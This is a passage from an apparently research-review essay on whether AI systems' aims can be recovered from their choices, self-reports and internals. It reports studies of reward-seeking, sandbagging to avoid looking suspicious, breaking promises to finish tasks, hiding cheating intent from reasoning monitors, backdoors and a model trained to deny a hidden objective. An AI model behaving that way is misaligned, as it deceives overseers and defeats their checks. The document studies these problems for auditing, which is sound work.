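Testing a statement on unseen examples can show that it fits only the old ones. This reveals a wrong goal only if the new examples include cases where the wrong goal and the right one give different results, such as doors opened in the wrong order. If the statement is vague, several people or models should instead apply it independently, and their agreement should be high. Their predictions should also be much better with the statement than without it, which is why reversing the AlpacaEval choices was so useful.

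An explanation can pass these tests and still name a feature that only occurs alongside the real cause. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) test for this in *RewardExplainer* by editing the answers. Suppose GPT-4o explains that a reward model preferred an answer because it was split into steps. Another language model adds steps to the losing answer and removes them from the winning one, changing as little else as possible. If the explanation is right, the losing answer's score should rise and the winning answer's should fall.

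GPT-4o's explanations correctly predicted the reward model's preferred answer 75% to 79% of the time, but they passed both edits only 35% to 38% of the time. Training smaller models on the results of such edits raised this to between 38% and 48%. Clumsy edits may have caused some of the failures, but someone who checked only the predictions would still have trusted the explanations far too much.

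He and his colleagues also used the explanations to find biases, such as higher scores for padded responses, and retrained the reward models to reduce them. One model's score on a reward-hacking benchmark rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so the explanations added only 2.5 percentage points.

Training a new agent on the statement can expose loopholes, as it did with the length problem, but an agent can fail even when the statement is right. On GRACE's ball-sorting task, agents failed every time with the true reward, so their failure with the recovered program did not show whether the program was correct.

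As with the rewards reconstructed from language models, the most important test would use an agent known to have learned the wrong goal. Given recordings of the CoinRun agent on its training levels, a language model might well write a reward for reaching the coin, since that is usually the goal in games with coins. None of the experiments with GRACE, inverse constitutional AI or PARED included such an agent.

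## What do a language model's choices and statements reveal about its aims?

Unlike a maze agent, a language model can answer questions about its aims. But training shapes the answers as well as the aims, so a stated preference is good evidence of an aim only if it predicts what the model does when it isn't being asked about its preferences.

### A utility function fitted to choices

GPT-4o may deny valuing the people of one country above those of another if someone asks it directly. To get past such answers, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave models many choices between two outcomes and looked for a pattern in their answers. They used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The prompt asked which state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers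 usually repeated each prompt ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

They then fitted a *random utility model*, which gives each outcome a utility that varies from one choice to the next. The utility of outcome $x$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, the researchers compare the gap between the two means with the combined spread:

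$$z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

The probability of choosing $x$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

This fit fails if a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$, because no set of mean utilities reproduces those choices. Across 23 models, the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better for more capable models, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed such a cycle. The larger models also valued a gamble at close to the average utility of its possible results, as a rational agent would. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

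The contents of the rankings attracted more attention than their consistency. The team fitted the curve $a \ln N + b$ to the utility of saving $N$ lives in each country and calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. GPT-4o also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

The choices behind these exchange rates may be less extreme than the rates suggest. Suppose that $a$ is 0.2 for both countries and every variance is 1. A ten-to-one rate then requires a utility gap of $0.2 \ln 10$, or 0.46, and a model with that gap would favour the preferred country in only 63% of choices between equal numbers of lives. The rate is large because utility rises slowly with the number of lives, so it takes many more lives to offset a small preference.

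Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's utilities. They had a larger model play six citizens for each question, with profiles drawn from US census data, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to match the citizens' votes. Its agreement with the majority on held-out questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political bias visibly shrank. This shows that training can change a model's stated preferences, but it is weaker evidence that the model's aim changed, because the training and the main test used the same kind of forced choice. In open questions, the model picked its own highest-utility option only 36.6% of the time before the fine-tuning and 30.0% afterwards.

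### What happens when the format changes

A forced choice makes a model express a preference even if it has none. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), GPT-4o compared lives in different countries on two rating scales. It favoured some countries on a four-point scale with no middle option, but chose "No preference" in every comparison on a five-point scale that offered it.

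Other models also use a neutral option when offered one. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when asked about their preferences, and they chose one of these answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues partly answered this worry. Some models always choose "A" when two outcomes are close in utility, whichever is listed first. Averaging over both orders turns that habit into a 50–50 split, and the utility model then fits the rest of the choices much better. So forced choices can show indifference, and a preference that remains after averaging is probably not just a habit of picking one letter. The rankings also stayed similar across seven languages, different wordings and labels, and prompts full of unrelated software logs, but all of these variations still forced the model to choose.

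Both results can be right. GPT-4o may favour one option when it has to choose and still call the options equal when it can. "No preference" could also be just the answer it was trained to give about human lives. Khan and colleagues conclude that models largely construct such answers in response to the question format, which seems too strong given how consistent the rankings are within one format. But a preference that disappears when the model is allowed to call the options equal is poor evidence of an aim.

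Another test also forces a model to choose between two options, but varies how good one of them is. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and each of 30 fixed alternatives. A model passes for a given ladder and alternative if it never chooses the ladder outcome less often as that outcome improves.

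When two versions from the same ladder appeared side by side, models picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average, but they passed the test against outside alternatives only 59.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning did best on that test, at 80.1%. GPT-5.4 scored 41.3% without reasoning and 58.6% with it, behind the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini in both cases, so larger models were not always more coherent.

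The test is strict, since one small dip across seven versions counts as a failure, and the curves mostly rose. It can also be too lenient because a flat line passes, which may have helped Opus 4.6, whose choices hardly changed with how good the ladder outcome was. Still, if a model identifies one outcome as better than another but chooses it less often than the worse one against the same alternative, it doesn't have the single ranking that the fitted utilities suggest.

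### Do preferred outcomes motivate the model?

People usually work harder for something they want. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do too. They first repeated the utility-fitting procedure with seven models, and the fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt said that the sponsor of a competition would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. This outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking.

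Three language models judged the entries without seeing the promised outcome. Over 8,400 pairs, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

The obvious explanation would be that the models were already writing as well as they could, or that the judges couldn't tell good work from bad. Three comparisons count against this:

| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won |
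|---|---|
| A more preferred outcome instead of a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| An added appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in the description of the writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

In the last row, however, models did worse work when winning would fund something harmful, so a promised consequence can affect their effort. But Zhou and Ackerman chose those causes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, rather than taking them from each model's ranking. A learned aversion to helping with harm would explain the result without any general drive to bring about preferred outcomes. The models may also have doubted that the sponsor existed.

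This makes the museum question from *Utility Engineering* less convincing. The model can answer freely, but its answer is still a statement of which option it prefers. The fitted utilities predicted nothing in Zhou and Ackerman's test, which is closer to what overseers need to know.

### Weights on honesty and kindness

Many of a model's choices involve a trade-off within one answer, such as how frankly to criticise a friend's cake. Psychologists already have a mathematical account of how people handle this. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, fitted it to language models. Each model read that someone privately gave a cake, poem or talk between one and five stars, and then chose what that person would say from eight options such as "not amazing". The account scores an utterance $u$ as

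$$U(u) = \omega_{inf}\, U_{inf}(u) + \omega_{soc}\, U_{soc}(u) + \omega_{pre}\, U_{pre}(u)$$

The first term is the logarithm of the probability that the listener infers the true rating. The second is the average rating the listener will infer, so it rewards kindness. The third rewards an utterance for conveying that the speaker strikes a particular balance between the first two.

Suppose a cake deserves one star. A listener who hears "terrible" is 90% sure that it deserves one star and expects 1.1 stars on average, while a listener who hears "not amazing" is 40% sure and expects 2. If we ignore the third term, a speaker with a weight of 0.7 on information and 0.3 on kindness scores "terrible" about 0.3 higher than "not amazing". With the weights reversed, "not amazing" scores about 0.4 higher. The fitting procedure infers the weights from many such choices.

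Models with reasoning turned on gave more weight to information than to kindness. Prompts that asked for one or the other shifted this balance in the expected direction, and by more than the same instructions shift it in people. Murthy and colleagues also tracked eight combinations of base model, feedback data and training method through preference training. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training, and the choice of base model appeared to matter more than the feedback data or the method. An auditor who knew only the feedback data might therefore predict the final trade-offs badly.

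The weights are easy to read, but they cover only three purposes the researchers chose in advance. On held-out answers, the fitted weights had an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar analysis to fifteen economic choice tests. It allows for occasional random lapses, so not every mistake counts as a preference. Neither analysis includes a term for wanting a good score from whoever grades the answer, so a model with that aim could easily look kind or informative.

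### Changing what the model believes about its grader

Reinforcement learning relies on a *grader*, the automated process that scores the model's outputs. One model might write honest answers because its developers want honesty, and another because the grader rewards it. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two models behave identically and receive the same reward, as did an agent that sought the coin and one that ran to the right in CoinRun. More training tasks won't distinguish the models if the second correctly anticipates the grader on those too.

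Langosco and colleagues could separate the two CoinRun aims by moving the coin. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did the equivalent by changing what a model believes. Their method works like this:

1. A language model writes about 4,600 fictional memos, articles and style guides implying that the grader prefers one thing, such as single quotation marks in code. It writes a similar number implying that the developers prefer the opposite.
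2. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the tested model on both sets. They fine-tune a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Both copies do the same tasks, and the researchers compare how often each uses single quotation marks.

Write $R_1$ for that rate in the copy that believes the grader wants single quotation marks, and $R_2$ for the rate in the other copy. The measure is the gap in log-odds:

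$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive gap means the model favors the grader, and a negative gap means it favors the developers. The documents describe what each party wants but never how AI systems behave, so the model can't simply copy behavior from them.

Changing one belief at a time didn't isolate the model's aim, because the model inferred other beliefs from the new one. The researchers had trained it to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law favoured a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. A model that learns only what the grader wants could likewise infer that users want the same thing. Telling the model that the grader and users want conflicting things removes that explanation for its behaviour.

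Stating the conflict in the prompt would be simpler, but models can recognise such a prompt as a test. In one case, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and then wrote code in the style that users were said to prefer.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did and the extra training was too weak to change that. The method also detected a change that the team had not produced, in a copy of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. Averaged over the grader's three rivals, the shift in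 favour of the grader was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating one.

The team then applied the method to four successive snapshots of OpenAI's o3. They came from a training run for capabilities without safety training, so they are not the model that OpenAI released. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the lean towards the grader grew during training, whether the alternative was users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Gaps in pairs without the grader changed much less, whereas a model that was just getting better at absorbing documents should have shifted on every pair. The growth in the lean towards the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

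Honesty gave the most striking result. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then cannot finish its work without breaking the promise. The figures show how often it did:

| Snapshot | Believes the grader wants the task finished and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

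The late snapshot broke its promise about as often before it had seen any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. It became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though it also believed the company's leadership wanted the task finished at any cost. A test about falsifying reports showed the same pattern.

This is better evidence about an aim than the fitted utilities, because it predicts what the model does under a new belief. It doesn't show whether the model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. It also ranks only the parties that the documents name. A gap of zero would be hard to interpret, since the documents might not have changed the model's beliefs, and a more capable model might notice that someone had planted the belief. The trend comes from a single training run.

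### What models can report about themselves

A model can describe its own tendencies accurately even when nobody has taught it what to say. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of choosing risky options over safe ones. The examples never described this tendency, but the model afterwards described itself as risk-seeking. Models trained to write insecure code also reported that their code was insecure. Some models could tell that they had a backdoor, a behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, though they usually could not name the trigger.

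A model that takes risks and calls itself bold may not have examined itself. Training might have made it play a bolder character in general, which would explain both the behavior and the description. Its report would be just as useful to an auditor, but it would be less trustworthy when describing dispositions that don't affect the character it presents.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether a model's reports can depend on what is happening inside it by adding known concepts to its activations. In one example, Lindsey recorded Claude Opus 4.1's activations on text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on an ordinary prompt. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts", asked whether it noticed one, and added the difference to its activations while it answered. The model reported an injected thought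 related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which it could have guessed the concept.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, more often than other models. Even when a model succeeded, the rest of its description might be invented. Training also affects how willing a model is to report anything, since some older Claude models did better in versions trained not to refuse requests.

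Another experiment shows how a report can depend on a model's activations and still be false. Lindsey inserted the unrelated word "bread" as Claude's answer, and Claude then said that the answer was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations that preceded the answer, Claude accepted the word as intended. Claude was apparently checking its earlier activations, which is a real form of self-knowledge, but its report was false because Lindsey had altered them.

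All of this concerns single concepts, and noticing a concept such as "bread" is much easier than describing an aim that shapes thousands of decisions. A model can also conceal an aim. The reward-model sycophant, which researchers trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, denies exploiting them when asked.

### Behaviour that the model does not mention

Modern models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning often reveals more than their replies to questions, but it is incomplete. Højmark and colleagues found that, on tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, two o3 snapshots reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

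A model's written reasoning can expose conduct that its finished work would hide. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes a model that obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". But a model may keep such thoughts out of its written reasoning. In a safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that models of this class could evade monitors of their written reasoning, mostly in tests that told them to try. OpenAI also rates Astra as less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

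An auditor could use matched tasks to check whether a model does weaker work without writing down why. The auditor would present the same coding problems as safety research in one set of prompts and as capabilities work in another. If the model consistently does worse under one description, the stated purpose must be affecting its work, whatever the model says. The comparison wouldn't reveal the motive, since ethical doubts about the work and a wish to obstruct it could produce the same gap.

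In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a model that cheated at coding tasks, penalising reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide the intention and went on cheating, so a developer who read only its reasoning would have thought that the training had worked. They therefore recommend that developers avoid putting strong training pressure on written reasoning.

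## Is there a goal inside a neural network that can be found and changed?

A language model's description of its aims can be wrong, so auditors would like to find the aims inside the network. Most attempts so far have used small agents that play games. Researchers have found where some of these networks track a target and how one plans its moves, and they have redirected agents by editing those parts. They have not found a stored objective that they could replace with any other.

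Researchers disagree about whether a neural network contains a goal that can be found. On one view, a capable agent has a general search process that serves a single objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization* calls such a system a *mesa-optimiser*, and the proposal to retarget the search assumes that advanced AI systems will be like this. A rival view, shard theory, holds that training builds up many separate drives that are active in different circumstances. A mouse in a maze could have one drive for nearby cheese and another for the upper right corner, so no single edit would replace its goal. Brown and Young's maze agents fit this view fairly well, since goals from early training persisted and influenced later ones. A more sceptical view is that a goal is just a description that helps an observer predict behaviour, so nothing in the network has to correspond to it.

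### Is a goal only a useful description?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure objectively whether a system is pursuing a goal. They start with MacDermott and colleagues' definition, under which a system is directed towards an outcome to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by assuming it optimises for that outcome. A mouse that heads for the cheese easily meets this definition, but its goal may be that piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. It may or may not still go if it had to wait until tomorrow to eat the cheese. More experiments could separate some of these descriptions, but there is always a finer distinction left to test.

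Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside would help. The same goal can take many physical forms, which philosophers call *multiple realisability*. Just as clocks can keep time with a pendulum or a quartz crystal, two networks might both seek cheese with nothing in common inside. A goal may also lie partly outside the agent. A mouse that has learned only to look for something yellow will find cheese if nothing else is yellow, but its network would not represent cheese.

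Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether networks encode their goals by training up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks were to separate two random clouds of points, with different clouds in each task. They then trained linear and non-linear probes to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither kind of probe did better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly.

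That conclusion seems too strong. Imagine a network with only two weights, which multiplies its input by the first and then by the second. Weights of 2 and 3, or −2 and −3, multiply the input by 6, while weights of 2 and −3, or −2 and 3, multiply it by −6. No linear probe on the two weights can separate the first two networks from the last two, although running them on the number 1 would. A non-linear probe could learn to multiply the weights, but larger networks have far more equivalent arrangements of weights, and 1,000 examples may be too few to learn them. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the kind of probe might explain the failure, but they think this unlikely because both linear and non-linear probes failed.

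The experiment also provides little evidence about agents, because its networks sorted points and never acted in an environment. Its probes had to find a code shared by hundreds of separately trained networks, whereas someone studying one agent can train a probe on that agent's activations and then edit those activations to see what changes. Multiple realisability still adds to the work, because a finding about one network may not carry over to the next.

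Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to using goals as a rule of thumb. For safety, they would rather watch agents in realistic simulations than look for goals inside them. But some models recognise tests, which is a problem for this approach and one of the main reasons for looking inside models.

### The channels that track the cheese

The mouse trained with cheese in a five-by-five block of the upper right corner is a good test case because it sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes for the corner. Mini and colleagues first tried to predict its choice from the layout of the maze, using 5,239 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner separate at a fork. They based the prediction on three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese along the path, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. It was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for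 always guessing the cheese.

Mini and colleagues take this as evidence that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context. But an agent with one fixed objective that valued both the cheese and the corner would also choose by distance. Straight-line distance is a better clue, because a mouse that can't walk through walls should care only about the length of the path. If straight-line distance also affects the choice, seeing cheese nearby may be triggering the mouse to pursue it, as shard theory would predict. However, leaving out straight-line distance lowered the accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and Mini and colleagues are less confident about its influence than about that of path length.

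They then looked at a layer about halfway through the network. Its activations form 128 grids, or *channels*, each of which is a rough map of the maze. They inspected the maps and found 11 channels with high activations where the cheese was.

To check what these channels do, the researchers ran the network on one maze while replacing the 11 channels' activations with their activations from a second maze. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 11% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in different places, the move changed in 40%. The channels therefore mostly convey where the cheese is, though they seem to convey something else as well, since the move sometimes changed even when the cheese was in the same place. In a similar test on 11 randomly chosen channels, the position of the cheese in the second maze made almost no difference.

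Next, they edited the channels by hand. They raised one activation at the point on the map that corresponded to a chosen square, removed the cheese, and scored how strongly the mouse headed for that square:

$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

Here $a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}$ are the moves on the shortest path to the square, and $P$ is the typical probability of each move, not a success rate. At a score of 0.647, the mouse has only a 1.3% chance of making ten correct moves in a row, although it may still reach the square by a longer route.

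They also made two steering vectors. The *cheese vector* is the activations for a maze with cheese minus those for the same maze without it. The *top-right vector* is the activations for a maze they altered so the mouse could get further into the top-right corner, minus those for the original maze.

| Edit | Effect |
|---|---|
| Set one activation in one channel to 5.5 | Average score of 0.647 over all squares in 13-by-13 mazes |
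| Set one activation in each of the 11 channels to 1 | Average score of 0.695 |
| Put real cheese on the square | Higher score than with either edit |
| Subtract the cheese vector | Mouse much less likely to go for the cheese |
| Add the cheese vector | No change |
| Add the top-right vector | Mouse more likely to go to the corner |
| Subtract the top-right vector | Mouse no less likely to go to the corner |

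Changing one number out of 32,768 can redirect the mouse, but it gives only partial control. The edits raised the score at every distance from the mouse's usual route to the upper right corner, but they worked best for squares near that route and less well farther away. Real cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways that the researchers did not find.

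### Moving a target is not changing a goal

In their online account of the work, Mini and colleagues suggest that the channels carry information about the cheese's location to the circuits that pursue it. If so, the single-activation edit gives those circuits a false location without changing them. The mouse would still be pursuing cheese, although the edit looks like a new goal because the mouse can ignore real cheese and go somewhere else.

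Making the mouse believe the cheese is somewhere else can send it to a chosen square, but can't make it seek something other than cheese. This method is also likely to work less well on more capable agents. CatGoddess, commenting on the maze study, agreed that changing what an agent believes about the cheese can redirect it, but doubted this would scale. If an agent makes complicated plans, its editors can't reliably work out which false belief would make it, say, sort balls into baskets.

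The cheese vector seems to work on perception too. Subtracting it usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. The top-right vector more plausibly changes the mouse's goal, and Mini and colleagues suspect that it raises the priority of the corner. But they made it by opening a path further into the corner, so it may just signal that such a path exists.

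*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* extends this work to an agent that must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, and then a gem. The network's first layer had separate channels for some of the objects, but in later layers the same channels responded to all of them at different strengths. A linear probe on one of the later layers identified the current target with 99.3% accuracy. Because the order never changes, though, the probe may have been detecting which keys were left.

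In a maze without locks, the agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key 94% of the time, and it could still find its way around. Steering it to the red key was harder. Subtracting 5.8 in the same layer worked only 52% of the time, and adding 0.3 in an earlier layer worked 75% of the time. It was difficult to predict which number would select which object.

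This probably happens because activations in this network rise as the agent collects keys, so raising them makes the start of the game look like a later stage. If so, this edit also changed the agent's picture of its situation rather than its aims. Setting activations to zero in chosen regions of the maze was more reliable and made the agent avoid those regions, whichever object they contained.

### Planning without a separate objective

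In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Researchers have repeatedly studied DRC(3,3), a network that learned the game by trial and error without a built-in simulator. It solves more puzzles when it has a few extra computation steps before it moves, which suggests that it plans. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues found the plans inside the network and could steer the agent by altering them. They describe this as the first evidence from inside such an agent that it had learned to plan.

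Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a probe to predict which way a box on each square would later move. It was over 90% accurate up to 50 steps ahead. When they edited the activations so that the probe predicted a different direction, the agent's move changed to match 49% of the time. The figure was 82.5% when they counted success with any alternative direction that avoided an obvious dead end. A probe for the next target predicted poorly, and editing the activations with it worked less than 5% of the time on average.

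A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how the same network makes its plans. They found that particular channels stand for moves in particular directions, so they could read a plan without a probe. The network builds a plan like this:

1. It marks possible moves next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends these into paths, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
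3. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative activations spread back along it and erase it.
4. When two paths compete for the same box, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

Erasing the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels cut the share of puzzles solved by 41%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 channels that don't hold paths. After the researchers multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 puzzle, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 ones. They found the same main mechanisms in four other networks they trained separately. So a finding can sometimes carry over to other networks despite multiple realisability, at least when the networks have the same design and training.

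Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimisers exist and that the agent is one. They regard the strength of a path's activation as a learned measure of its value, and point out that this measure differs from the training reward. Training subtracted 0.1 from the reward per step, but the activations ignore path length. The agent usually takes the shorter path anyway, because shorter paths connect a box to a target sooner. By exploiting this, the researchers could make the agent take the longer of two paths.

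It is well established that the network plans, but the evidence that it chooses plans by their value is weaker. In the earlier study, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best. They found no representation of a plan's value and concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense. The later work found that plans compete, but which plan wins depends largely on which path connects first, and a built-in bias towards some directions can break a tie. Whether that counts as choosing the most valuable plan is partly a matter of definition, as Rajcic and Søgaard would expect.

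Neither study isolated an objective that someone could replace. The aim of getting boxes onto targets seems to be built into the weights that start paths at the target squares. Every Sokoban puzzle has the same aim, so solving them did not require the network to store it separately. The edits changed a box's route, but when the researchers stopped forcing a bad plan on the agent, it usually made a better one and went back to solving the puzzle.

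### Looking for the objective in the weights

Before Arun Jose and Colognese proposed detecting objectives inside AI systems, Jose tried to isolate one by changing an agent's reward. Jose trained a small agent on one reward long enough for it to know its environment well, then trained it on a different reward in the same environment. Ideally, the second round would change little except the objective, so the weights that changed would show where the objective was. But this works only if the agent works out its behaviour from its knowledge and objective each time it acts. If training builds the behaviour directly into the weights, those weights change too, and Jose couldn't separate these changes from changes to the objective.

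Jose then tried reversing the change. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the weights before and after the second round, the reversed agent has the weights

$$\theta_A - (\theta_B - \theta_A)$$

and should avoid whatever the second reward favoured. Jose briefly retrained this agent on the first reward to restore its general competence, but it showed no such tendency. In retrospect, Jose thought this unsurprising, because opposite changes to a network's weights need not have opposite effects. In the network with two weights, changing 2 and 3 to 3 and 4 raises their product from 6 to 12, but the opposite change, to 1 and 2, lowers it only to 2.

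Jose suggested training copies of the network on many different rewards and averaging the changes, so that changes unrelated to the objective might cancel out. Jose regretted not first working out what an objective inside a network would look like. An agent might contain only a pointer to something in its environment, or a collection of habits, in which case there would be no separate objective to find.

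Another researcher tried to get a small agent to keep its goal separate by changing the goal often. The agent collected keys in a four-by-four grid, and the reward alternated between favouring blue keys and favouring purple ones. By the end of most training periods, the agent earned 0.9 to 0.95 out of a possible 1 on the current colour, although it had needed more than one period to reach that level the first time. It was therefore not relearning the game from scratch each time, and perhaps only a small part of the network was switching. The researcher planned to transplant that part between versions of the agent that sought different colours, or to edit it so that the agent sought a colour that no reward had favoured. Only the training was complete when the researcher described this plan.

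*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports a transplant carried out on an agent in Craftax, a game where the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. The agent was a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, with about 5 million weights. Linear probes on its activations accurately predicted which goal it was pursuing, but probes on the raw description of the game did just as well. For example, an agent standing next to coal with a pickaxe will probably mine the coal, and one can predict that without reading its activations. Steering with the probes' vectors did not make the agent pursue other goals.

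Transplanting weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one for killing cows, and copied the changed weights into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights made the original agent do as well on the new reward as the retrained copy. *Searching for Goals*, another account of the same work, reports that the retraining heavily penalised changes to the weights. That favours solutions with small changes, which makes the success of a small transplant less surprising.

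The researcher thinks the transplants strengthened reflexes, such as mining coal when it is near, and did not redirect any long-term planning. Different goals also seemed to involve different weights, with no common location where someone could write a new goal. Each transplant needs a copy of the agent that has already trained on the new reward, so it changes the agent's behaviour without anyone reading its old objective. Language models might be less limited, because their training text could have taught them about almost any goal people would want to give them.

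### A language model in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the open model GPT-OSS-20B a text map and told it to walk to a goal square, one move at a time. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it always succeeded. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

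They then trained probes to identify what was on each square from the activations of a single layer. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe was right 39% of the time, while a probe with a hidden layer was right 76% of the time. The second probe usually labelled the goal square correctly but often gave neighbouring squares the same label. The squares it rated most likely to hold the goal and the agent were, on average, less than two steps from the correct ones, even on 15-by-15 grids. The activations therefore contain an approximate map of the grid. But a probe with a hidden layer can do some of the computation itself, so its success is weaker evidence that the model has the map in a form it can readily use.

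After the model wrote out its reasoning, the probe's accuracy fell from about 75% to 60%, but a separate probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 42% to 66%. Longer plans were much harder to recover. The best accuracy for the first five moves was 7.3%, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

Arghal and colleagues also asked whether the model's mistakes made sense given its blurry map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded grid. This is suggestive, but two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so some mistakes would look right by chance even on a poor map. The real grid also fit the model's moves better overall, with about 87% of them optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on the decoded one.

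Arghal and colleagues tested whether the map affects the model's moves by replacing activations with those from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Replacing them in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had read the map, had no effect. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations in every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it answers. Replacing everything the model computes from the grid is nearly the same as showing it another grid, so this doesn't show that the decoded map guides its moves, and the researchers leave that question open.

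Even a successful edit would only have moved the target, as in the maze network. The prompt told the model to reach the goal square, so finding that square in its activations reveals little about what training led it to pursue. Its tendency to move toward useless keys is a better candidate for a learned aim, but the probes covered only the agent, the goal, walls and open squares.

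## Can auditors find an objective that training has hidden?

Researchers have rarely tried to recover an objective from a system they knew had learned the wrong one. They can't use ordinary models for this test because nobody knows for certain what objectives those models pursue. Instead, they can train a model to pursue an unusual objective and to deny doing so, then give it to auditors who aren't told the objective. They can check whether the auditors identified it correctly, and later use the same model to test whether an edit suppresses it.

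### Building the reward-model sycophant

The best-known model of this kind comes from Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The researchers invented 52 biases for the reward models used in RLHF. One was that reward models give high scores to recipes containing chocolate, even if the recipe is for an omelette. They then gave Claude 3.5 Haiku three kinds of training:

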